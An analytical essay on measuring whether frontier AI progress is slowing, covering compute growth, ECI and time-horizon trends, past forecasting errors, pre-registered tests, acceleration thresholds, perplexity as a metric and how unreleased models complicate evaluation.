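The harder limit comes when the leading companies can no longer grow by taking a larger share of the world's compute. If OpenAI and Anthropic had a fifth of the world's supply and quadrupled their compute each year while the total tripled, they would have about 80% of it within five years. Their growth would then have to fall to the industry's rate. Epoch AI calculates that to keep their compute quadrupling, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI infrastructure every year from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, which would be possible only if AI greatly sped up economic growth. If compute growth did fall, AI progress would slow rather than stop, because existing chips would still work and new ones would still improve.

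A slowdown in compute growth should appear first in chip sales. The computing power sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth is slowing further, but it is not statistically significant. It may also reflect customers waiting for Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, which had not yet appeared in the company's sales by July 2026. If growth is still slowing once Rubin is selling in large numbers, the effect on released models would probably begin in late 2027 or 2028.

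## How earlier claims of a slowdown turned out

Since 2024, people have repeatedly taken a delayed or disappointing model as evidence that AI progress was slowing. Others have forecast progress that came late or not at all. Later scores show where both groups went wrong.

### The "wall" of late 2024

Anthropic planned to release Claude Opus 3.5, then its next large model, in 2024. Late that year, Amodei said only that it would arrive "at some point". The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline* presented the lack of a date as part of a wider slowdown. OpenAI and Google were reportedly also struggling with delays and disappointing results, and The Decoder wrote that language models had made no major leap since GPT-4. People began to say that AI was hitting a wall.

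Frontier progress had already sped up from 6 to 14 ECI points a year with the first reasoning models in September, according to Epoch AI's later figures.

Ho and colleagues did not publish the ECI method until 2025, so the index was unavailable at the time, but individual benchmarks already showed rapid gains. In *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?*, a journalist withdrew a June 2024 prediction that the next generation of models would disappoint. The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 4.4% to about 72% in a year. The higher score came from OpenAI's o3, which the company announced on 20 December. The next day, headlines in the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal, Bloomberg and Wired still suggested that progress was slowing. According to the journalist, most people didn't notice the improvement because they never ask a chatbot graduate-level science questions.

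People who predicted a slowdown were partly right about pretraining. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, still thought it was delivering weaker returns than in the past. But the pessimists wrongly assumed that if progress from pretraining slowed, AI progress as a whole would too.

The reasons for the delays would have misled even a careful forecaster. In the earlier invented example, one disappointing model raised the probability of a slowdown from 20% to 43%. A second disappointing model, from another company, would raise it to 69% if the two results were independent. They weren't, because both companies were scaling up the same kind of training and could run into the same problem. The scores of the new reasoning models, which anyone could test, were the better guide.

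o3 also shows what a gap between demonstration and release can do to a chart. OpenAI demonstrated the model in December 2024 but did not release it until April 2025, and the longest wait for a new ECI record since September 2024 fell between those dates. A forecaster who knew about the demonstration had good reason not to read much into the wait. But demonstrations can raise expectations too far. Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, recalls that o3's rollout was slow and underwhelming compared with what people had expected in December.

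### GPT-5 and the gloom of late 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The public saw it as a massive flop, but it was right on the existing trend, according to the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026).

Greenblatt also became less confident that AI would soon automate AI research. He explained why in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), which relied heavily on the doubling time of METR's 50% time horizon:

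| Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Long-run average | 210 days |
| 2024 | 185 days |
| 2025, up to August | 135 days |
| Greenblatt's forecast for the next two years | 170 days |

By these figures, progress had sped up. Greenblatt still lengthened his timelines because he had thought a much larger acceleration was plausible, with horizons of about 8 hours by August. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. He also noted that the faster pace of 2025 could have come from a single jump at o3, followed by a return to roughly the old rate.

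He cut the probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. He thought that meeting the earlier date would probably require AI to complete month-long tasks 80% of the time by the start of 2028. For that to happen, the length of tasks AI can complete would have to double every 96 days, and he gave this a 25% chance. Even then, he expected it to take more than another year to automate research engineering, and perhaps 3 to 18 months after that to automate the rest of AI research. In a reply to a reader, he said that the update was not mostly about GPT-5, and that he had used its release as an occasion to write up the year so far (Redwood Research, 2025).

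His forecast soon proved too slow. At one doubling every 170 days, the horizon would have reached just under 5 hours by early February 2026, when METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours. The comparison is rough, because METR had changed its tasks since his forecast and the interval around its Opus 4.6 estimate extended down to 5 hours.

By spring 2026, Greenblatt had raised his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he wrote that Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had clearly beaten his expectations, and that Opus 4.6 then beat them again. He now estimated the doubling time for 2025 at about three and a half months. He had also given AI agents two very large software projects, and they did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work.

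Greenblatt was most clearly wrong about software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. He had expected AI's time horizon on these tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but later revised this to about 20 times. He still found AI's judgement poor in many fields, and thought it was improving much more slowly than AI's ability to carry out tasks.

He had expected 2026 to be slightly slower than 2025, but now expected it to be faster. Even so, thezvi reports that he expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, compared with METR's central estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic.

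Other people had become more pessimistic in late 2025 for broader reasons, which Wiblin set out in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (January 2026). Reasoning models had become much better at mathematics and code, but that had not made them good at messier jobs such as booking a flight. More than two-thirds of their gains seemed to come from longer thinking time, which is expensive to keep increasing. The models also didn't learn on the job as a new employee does.

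Wiblin later said that the episode might be the worst-timed thing he had ever published, because programmers had discovered in December that Opus 4.5 could finish substantial projects alone. As far as he could tell, nobody had made progress on getting models to learn on the job, which critics had called essential. He also withdrew much of the argument about thinking time after Redwood analyzed the costs.

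The concern about messy work has held up better. In July, Wiblin described a café in Stockholm that an AI agent had been managing for two months. The agent obtained permits and ran a small staff, but it ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no way to cook them, and the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000.

In autumn 2025, the ECI could not have settled whether AI progress was slowing, because GPT-5 was on the trend line but the most recent record scores suggested a misleadingly slow pace.

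### "Surprisingly slow" in spring 2026

When GPT-5.5 was released in April 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that recent AI progress had been "surprisingly slow". Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had published results for Claude Mythos Preview, which was about five months ahead of the company's own trend.

Pachocki called AI progress "surprisingly slow" while arguing that it was about to speed up, with "extremely significant improvements in the medium term", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*. He was apparently comparing recent progress with what he thought possible, and The Decoder quotes no measurement to support the remark. The Decoder suggests that he was optimistic because GPT-5.5 could become the base for a new generation of reasoning models, as GPT-4o had been for o1 and o3.

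Mythos was a jump relative to Anthropic's earlier models, but Todd reported outside estimates that put it at about 161 on the ordinary ECI, close to the trend for the whole field.

The public scores don't support "slow" if it means below trend. GPT-5.5 Pro, released the same day, raised the ECI record by 3.1 points and was about 1.5 points above Epoch AI's trend line. But this doesn't refute Pachocki, since someone who expects an acceleration can be disappointed by steady progress.

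In July, Wiblin drew the more testable conclusion that Mythos was a one-off jump, because Anthropic's progress in the two months between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 had been at the old rate. He warned that two data points were too few to be sure, and METR's later evidence from unreleased models supports that warning more than it supports a one-off jump.

### Forecasts that ran ahead of reality

*AI 2027*, the scenario published in April 2025, made enough numerical predictions for its authors to grade it. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), they estimated how fast each quantity had moved compared with the scenario, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. Overall, progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace by early 2026, but the individual results varied widely:

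| Prediction | *AI 2027* | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The time horizon result depends on which forecast is used for comparison. METR's 80% horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the 2025 model that led to the scenario's dates. It grew only 0.66 times as fast as the originally published curve, which contained an error.

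The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. The authors averaged by category because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned compute. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%.

AI Futures Project regraded the scenario in August 2026 and put AI progress at 70–90% of the predicted pace. That doesn't necessarily mean AI progress had sped up, since the group had dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025.

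*AI 2027* also described faster progress than its authors expected when they published it. AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) explains that the scenario's timeline resembled lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they started writing. According to Wiblin, by publication the authors expected AI to surpass human programmers about a year and a half later than in the scenario.

Progress at 65% of the scenario's pace would still be very fast. AI would go from fully automating coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029, instead of during 2027.

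Some company leaders' predictions have not come true by the dates they gave. Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code by sometime between June and September 2025, but Wiblin reports that the figure at Anthropic was 80% in mid-2026. Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 was mostly false, according to *2025 in AI predictions*.

Another Anthropic forecast, from March 2025, has not been settled yet. The company expected AI as capable as Nobel Prize winners across most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. Greenblatt gave this a 6% chance in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. He estimated that AI would have to automate research engineering almost completely by December 2026 to stay on that schedule. METR's interviews at Anthropic this autumn suggest that Claude was still far from doing so. Greenblatt would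 count the forecast as wrong if AI clearly can't do such work by July 2027.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with progress over the previous 18 months and found that most people had instead expected too little. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, as did Todd himself. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they promised in six months usually took 6 to 18 months.

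### What moves today's forecasts

The AI Futures Project updates its forecasts often enough to show what changes its members' minds. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They cited METR's time horizons, rapid revenue growth from coding agents, and the grading of *AI 2027*. In the comments, they confirmed that impressive new models affect their forecasts considerably and that the opinions of AI lab staff affect them only a little.

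In August, they added a method based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a constant rate:

time to milestone = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 now and 20 at the milestone, with a doubling time of five months. That gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, and a date of May 2028. A doubling time of three and a half months, closer to what Anthropic's staff surveys suggested, would bring the date forward to November 2027.

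This calculation doesn't use release dates. Since August, the group's forecasts have also assumed that development goes as fast as technically feasible, so Anthropic's decision to postpone a training run does not by itself change them. Holding back a release could still affect the forecasts indirectly, by reducing revenue or keeping an impressive model from outside testers.

METR's evidence from unreleased models then changed the forecasts much more. Before November, Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace a company's human researchers before 2029. On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that this would probably happen in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They calculated that AI was already speeding up research as much as *AI 2027* had predicted it would five months later.

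This is a large change to base on an estimate whose most important evidence is still secret. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who says METR's report "is missing too much", and METR's Ajeya Cotra also wants far more concrete evidence. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of such AI in 2027 at slightly below 50%. He thinks many people are revising their views now because they failed to do so months ago, and that some are overreacting.

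Forecasts on Metaculus seem to have followed the general mood more closely in 2025. According to Wiblin, the site's forecast date for strong artificial general intelligence moved from July 2031 to November 2033 that year. The frontier rose at its faster rate throughout, so a slower ECI trend can't explain the change. It may reflect doubts about whether AI's skills would carry over to messy work.

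Sceptics often want a different kind of evidence. Naam relies on measurements of real work inside companies, which a delayed release need not affect. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the field, predicted that no single system would complete more than four of a set list of tasks by the end of 2025. That prediction is about capability, but it could look correct if the only model able to complete more than four were kept secret. Wiblin reports that Marcus and Yann LeCun, another prominent sceptic, once thought AI that could replace a human worker was decades away, and now think it is about ten years away.

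People can therefore agree about the trend and still disagree about what it implies. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that some people may have long timelines because they expect slow progress on benchmarks, and others because they doubt that benchmarks measure what matters. New ECI scores would influence the first group much more than the second.

### How much a few cases can prove

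Most of these mistakes came from comparing progress with something other than its earlier rate, such as hopes for one method, a personal forecast or a fictional scenario. A forecaster who hears that AI is slowing down should ask what baseline the claim uses. These cases are also a reason to wait for several releases before concluding that progress has slowed or sped up, since the mood of late 2025 changed within about two months.

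These three mistaken claims of a slowdown are weak evidence that the next one will be wrong. Even if half of all such claims were correct, three chosen at random would all be wrong one time in eight. These three were also not chosen at random, because people are more likely to remember a claim of a slowdown if dramatic progress followed it.

The earlier claims of a slowdown all come from a period of about two years when the leading companies' compute was growing several-fold a year and a new training method was producing large gains. How those claims turned out is weak evidence of what would happen if compute growth slowed sharply or that method stopped working.

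## Deciding what would confirm or refute a slowdown

Anyone who decides what counts as a slowdown after seeing the scores can find one in almost any year. The four ECI records between April and October 2025 would have been enough to claim one. Writing the test down beforehand prevents this. The test has to specify the measure, the baseline period, the rule for dating models, the observation window and the size of change that counts. It should also define when there is too little data for a verdict.

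### Two tests for 2027

This table gives one test for the ECI and one for a time-horizon suite that still has room at the top:

| | ECI | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Epoch AI's score | Logarithm of the 80% horizon |
| Baseline | The 13 records from September 2024 to June 2026, now 14.2 points a year | At least eight older models, re-run on the new tasks; assumed here to double every four months |
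| Models counted | New public records | Main releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google |
| Date of a model | Public release | Public release |
| Window | 1 January to 31 December 2027 | The same |
| Slowdown | Fitted rate below 75% of the baseline, now 10.7 points a year | Fewer than 2.25 doublings a year, instead of 3 |
| No verdict | Fewer than four records | Fewer than eight models, or a model that passes 80% of the longest tasks |

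In both tests, the cut-off is halfway between unchanged progress and a halving. With four records spread evenly over the year and the scatter assumed earlier, the ECI test has about a 5% chance of a false alarm and about a 5% chance of missing a halving. It can't reliably detect smaller changes. If progress had slowed by exactly a quarter, the test would have a 50% chance of indicating a slowdown.

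Epoch AI revises old scores, so at the end of 2027 the forecaster should refit the baseline to the same 13 models, using the same edition of the data as for the new records.

The old average of one record every 53 days works out to about seven a year. Fewer than four in a year would be a reason to check whether labs are holding back releases, but the count wouldn't show whether progress had slowed. Even an on-trend year could start with months of no new records. Epoch AI's trend line reaches 170 on 1 January, so if GPT-6.2 Astra's reported score of 174 is right, a model exactly on the line won't beat it until mid-April.

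A delay during the window is a bigger problem. If the whole frontier slipped by six weeks in the middle of the year, the fitted rate would fall from 14.2 to about 11.7 points a year, most of the way to the cut-off, even though the underlying rate had not changed. If a leading company announces a pause, the forecaster therefore also fits a line that can drop once, at the date when the pause should affect releases. Allowing the drop roughly doubles the error in the slope. If the two fits disagree, the forecaster extends the window by six months.

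The time-horizon test works only if the suite has long enough tasks. Suppose the best model's 80% horizon is two hours at the start of the year. Three doublings would take it to 16 hours, and half as many would take it to just under six, so the suite needs plenty of tasks longer than 16 hours. A test of the 50% horizon would need far longer tasks. On the success curve used earlier for Claude Opus 4.6, a model with an 80% horizon of 16 hours has a 50% horizon of about 160 hours, or four working weeks.

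This test is also less precise. If horizons typically differ from the trend by a factor of 1.4, a test using eight models spread over a year would be wrong about 8% of the time, in either direction.

### Reading several measures together

The forecaster should also decide beforehand how to read public scores alongside the other evidence:

| Pattern | Likeliest reading | What to look at next |
|---|---|---|
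| Public scores are flat, but unreleased models keep improving | Companies are holding models back or taking longer to release them | An outside evaluator's scores, then the size of the jump when a model comes out |
| Public and unreleased scores are both flat while compute grows | Current methods bring smaller gains, or the extra compute serves customers | The compute used in the newest training runs |
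| Both are flat after training pauses | A one-time loss of progress | The rate across the first models trained after the pause |
| Scores rise only on tasks that software can check | Progress has become narrower | A fixed set of open-ended tasks, graded by people who don't know which model did them |
| Every measure is at its ceiling | No verdict | Harder tasks, with both old and new models run on them |

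The strongest evidence of a slowdown would be flat scores both inside and outside the laboratories, despite training runs much larger than the previous ones. A pause in training can explain why scores are lower, but not why they are still rising more slowly than before long after work resumes.

The ECI might not show it if progress narrowed to checkable tasks, so a forecaster who cares about research judgement needs to test that separately. Graders' standards can drift, so they should regrade the old models' work when they grade the new models' work.

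### How much one delay should count

The tests above take a year, and companies will delay models in the meantime. The forecaster can use the earlier Bayes' rule calculation to work out how far each delay should move their estimate. The only inputs are a starting probability and a likelihood ratio (how many times as likely such a delay is if progress has slowed as if it is on trend).

Suppose the forecaster starts with a 20% probability of a slowdown, or odds of 1 to 4. A company then delays a model because of weak results, and such a delay is twice as likely in a slowdown as without one. The odds become 2 to 4, or 33%. If the company instead delays the model for safety reasons, and that is equally likely either way, the probability stays at 20%.

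All these numbers are assumptions, and there are too few well-documented delays to estimate them properly. It is easy to see what happens when they change:

| Likelihood ratio | Starting at 10% | Starting at 20% | Starting at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (more likely on trend) | 5% | 11% | 25% |
| 1 (equally likely) | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| 2 (twice as likely in a slowdown) | 18% | 33% | 57% |
| 3 (three times as likely) | 25% | 43% | 67% |

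Two forecasters who agree that a delay has a ratio of 2 can still end up at 18% and 57% if they started from different probabilities. They should record their starting probabilities as well as their ratios, preferably before the next delay.

A single delay is much weaker evidence than a full year of scores. With 5% error rates in both directions, a failed ECI test is 19 times as likely after a halving as on trend. A failure would raise the probability of a halving from 20% to 83%, and a pass would lower it to about 1%. These probabilities are too extreme to use because they leave out smaller slowdowns, but they show why a forecaster shouldn't let a few delays outweigh the test.

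### A threshold for a break in the trend

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a threshold for the opposite change, a dangerous acceleration. A company would cross it if a model caused AI progress to run at least five times faster than trend for at least three months.

To apply it, an evaluator compares a company's newest frontier model with an earlier one that came out at least three months before:

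*r* = (*C*₂ − *C*₁) / (*t*₂ − *t*₁).

Here *C* is a capability score and *t* is a date. The threshold is *r*/*r*₀ ≥ 5, where *r*₀ is the rate in a fixed baseline period. Anterola and colleagues prefer to measure *C* on the ECI because METR's time horizon was close to saturation by May 2026.

The numbers were chosen to fit rules the companies had already written. OpenAI's framework describes a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's describes two years of progress in one year. Three months at five times the normal speed adds 12 extra months of progress, the same as a year at double speed.

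Claude Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold. It scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index, against 145 for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out 134 days earlier. That is a gain of 43.6 points a year, or 2.66 times a baseline of 16.4.

The ratio depends heavily on the dating rule. Moving Mythos Preview to 24 February, when Anthropic's staff first used it, while leaving Opus 4.5 at its release date would raise the ratio to 3.9. Anterola and colleagues would rather use internal dates for every model, but companies don't always publish them. They also warn that a company could delay a release to stay under the threshold. For example, a gain of 21 points in 92 days is just over five times the baseline, but a two-week delay would reduce it to 4.4 times.

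The paper also warns that the threshold is backward-looking, because a model's score reflects work done before that model could help with research. It warns too that the threshold doesn't identify the cause. To find the cause, an evaluator would need to check whether AI is getting better at AI research and whether training or experimental compute has departed from its own trend. Both warnings apply equally to slowdowns.

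Comparing two models can reveal a fivefold acceleration but is poor at detecting a slowdown. At the baseline rate, scores rise about 4 points in three months. At five times that rate, they would rise about 20, which is far more than the error in the scores. At a fifth of the baseline rate, they would rise about 1 point, and that 3-point shortfall is only slightly larger than the error in the difference between two scores. Testing for a slowdown therefore requires fitting a line to the scores of several models.

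Even a numerical threshold can leave too much to judgement. Anthropic's own rule depends on whether AI has doubled the rate of progress. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of its risk report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the main indicators in that version.

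METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold, though METR agreed that catastrophic risks from them were low. People can settle such a case from an estimate of 1.97 only if the rule also specifies which indicator to use, how to treat its error and who decides.

### Perplexity, a measure that needs no release

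In November 2026, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed that companies compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. He published the company's internal figures since GPT-3.5 in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He suggested that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not exceed them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. He did not set a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

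To calculate perplexity, a developer gives the model text that it did not see in training and records the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next. For *N* tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*.

Lower is better. OpenAI uses a fixed snapshot of its own code as the text, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. If its figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, they convert to these typical (geometric mean) probabilities for the correct token:

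| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| OpenAI's model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further major capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% |

Perplexity would be useful when releases are late, because a company can measure it as soon as pretraining ends. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's perplexity chart includes an internal model that comes after GPT-6.2. The chart shows a steep improvement in 2026, which Pachocki attributes mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. Pretraining doesn't appear to be slowing down, at least at OpenAI.

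But perplexity alone would have wrongly indicated a slowdown for years. thezvi points out that it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Over the same period, capability rose about 28 ECI points, from roughly 125 (converted from Ho and colleagues' estimate for GPT-4) to 153. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from reasoning and other post-training. Perplexity doesn't capture these gains, which Pachocki lists among the measure's weaknesses.

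The way progress was measured may also explain some of the flat stretch. OpenAI changed its tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, which could hide some improvement. Toby Ord suspects the chart's shape is an artefact, according to thezvi, who doubts it.

Different tokenisers also make it hard to compare companies' models. If one tokeniser averages four bytes per token and another averages three, two equally good models could have log-perplexities of 0.80 and 0.60, although both need about 0.29 bits to encode each byte of text. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, has suggested that companies may need to report bits per byte for this reason. Microsoft could compare its MAI-2 Base directly with OpenAI's models only because they share a tokeniser and OpenAI let Microsoft use the same text. MAI-2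 Base scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

A flattening curve may not mean slower progress either. Text is never fully predictable, so prediction error has a floor that no model can go below, and nobody knows where it is. If the floor were 0.60, a drop from 0.99 to 0.91 would remove 21% of the avoidable error. A later drop from 0.76 to 0.72 would remove 25%, though it is half as large.

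Perplexity is therefore best used to track one company's pretraining over time, with the same text and tokeniser, alongside a capability score for the finished models. If perplexity stops improving while capability scores rise, post-training is driving progress. If both stop improving in unreleased models, delayed releases can't be the reason. Anthropic has not published comparable figures, and thezvi thinks legal limits on what the company can say after its share sale may prevent it from doing so before 14 December.

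### Moving the baseline or the measure

A forecaster who updates the baseline each year can miss a steady slowdown, even while following every rule of the test. Suppose progress slows by 20% a year. The first year's rate would be 11.4 points, above the cut-off of 10.7. If 11.4 then became the new baseline, the next year's rate of 9.1 would also pass, because it is only 20% lower. After three years, the rate of progress would have almost halved without failing the test. Anterola and colleagues insist on a fixed baseline because updating it could also hide a steady acceleration, which would keep raising the trend and might never appear to break it.

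A baseline chosen in advance can still be unrepresentative. According to Infobae, METR acknowledges that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low, which would make Anthropic's recent acceleration look larger than it was. Forecasters can address this by choosing two baselines in advance and reporting the result against both.

Changing the measure is just as tempting. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported METR's results for Claude Opus 4.5. The model's 50% time horizon was a record 4 hours 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. An optimist could accurately have quoted the first figure and a pessimist the second.

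When looking for AI that speeds up its own development, Todd would give Anthropic's index more weight than Epoch AI's, because Anthropic's probably contains more coding and agentic tasks, while Epoch AI's depends more on mathematics at the top. Preferring one measure is sound if the forecaster chooses it in advance, because checking several raises the chance of a false alarm. If five independent measures each have a 5% false alarm rate, there is a 23% chance that at least one will show an apparent slowdown when nothing has changed.

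### When hidden models stop being an excuse

Companies do sometimes hold back better models, as METR's evidence from Anthropic suggests. But a forecaster could use hidden models to explain away any flat chart. To make the explanation testable, the forecaster should name the companies and a date by which evidence should appear.

If delayed releases explain a flat public frontier, scores should jump when the holds end. If the frontier had been flat for six months while the laboratories stayed on trend, their best models should score about 7 points above the old record. If the leading companies released their held models and the best gained only 2 points, the shortfall would be about twice the error in comparing two scores. The forecaster should abandon the explanation if several of the released models fell short in the same way.

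An outside evaluator could refute it sooner by finding that the best unreleased models were no better than the public ones. The evaluator would have to check every company that could plausibly have the most capable model, since a result from Anthropic alone wouldn't show whether OpenAI had a better one. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that periodic assessments of a whole company are more promising for judging misalignment risk than assessments of one model at its release. Periodic assessments would also help in checking for a slowdown, because a company couldn't postpone them by delaying a launch.

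Anthropic's Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 allow a more specific test, because METR has published when their training finished. Evaluators should compare each model with the public record at that time. For example, Model 4 finished training in September or October, when the record was 167. If its original version would have scored below 167, it was not hidden progress at the frontier. A much better score at release next spring wouldn't change this, since Anthropic could have improved the model in the meantime. Evaluators should therefore keep the scores of the version that existed when training ended.

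Companies' own forecasts could also help. thezvi reports that METR's access at Anthropic included forecasts of a future model's metrics. If a company gave such forecasts to an evaluator before training, a large shortfall would be evidence of disappointing progress even if the model stayed secret.

Inside access won't always produce a clear answer. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Evaluators therefore also need to choose their measure and cut-off before they see the data. If the forecaster's deadline passes with neither a release nor an outside assessment, hidden models may still exist, but that possibility should no longer be a reason to dismiss a failed public test.
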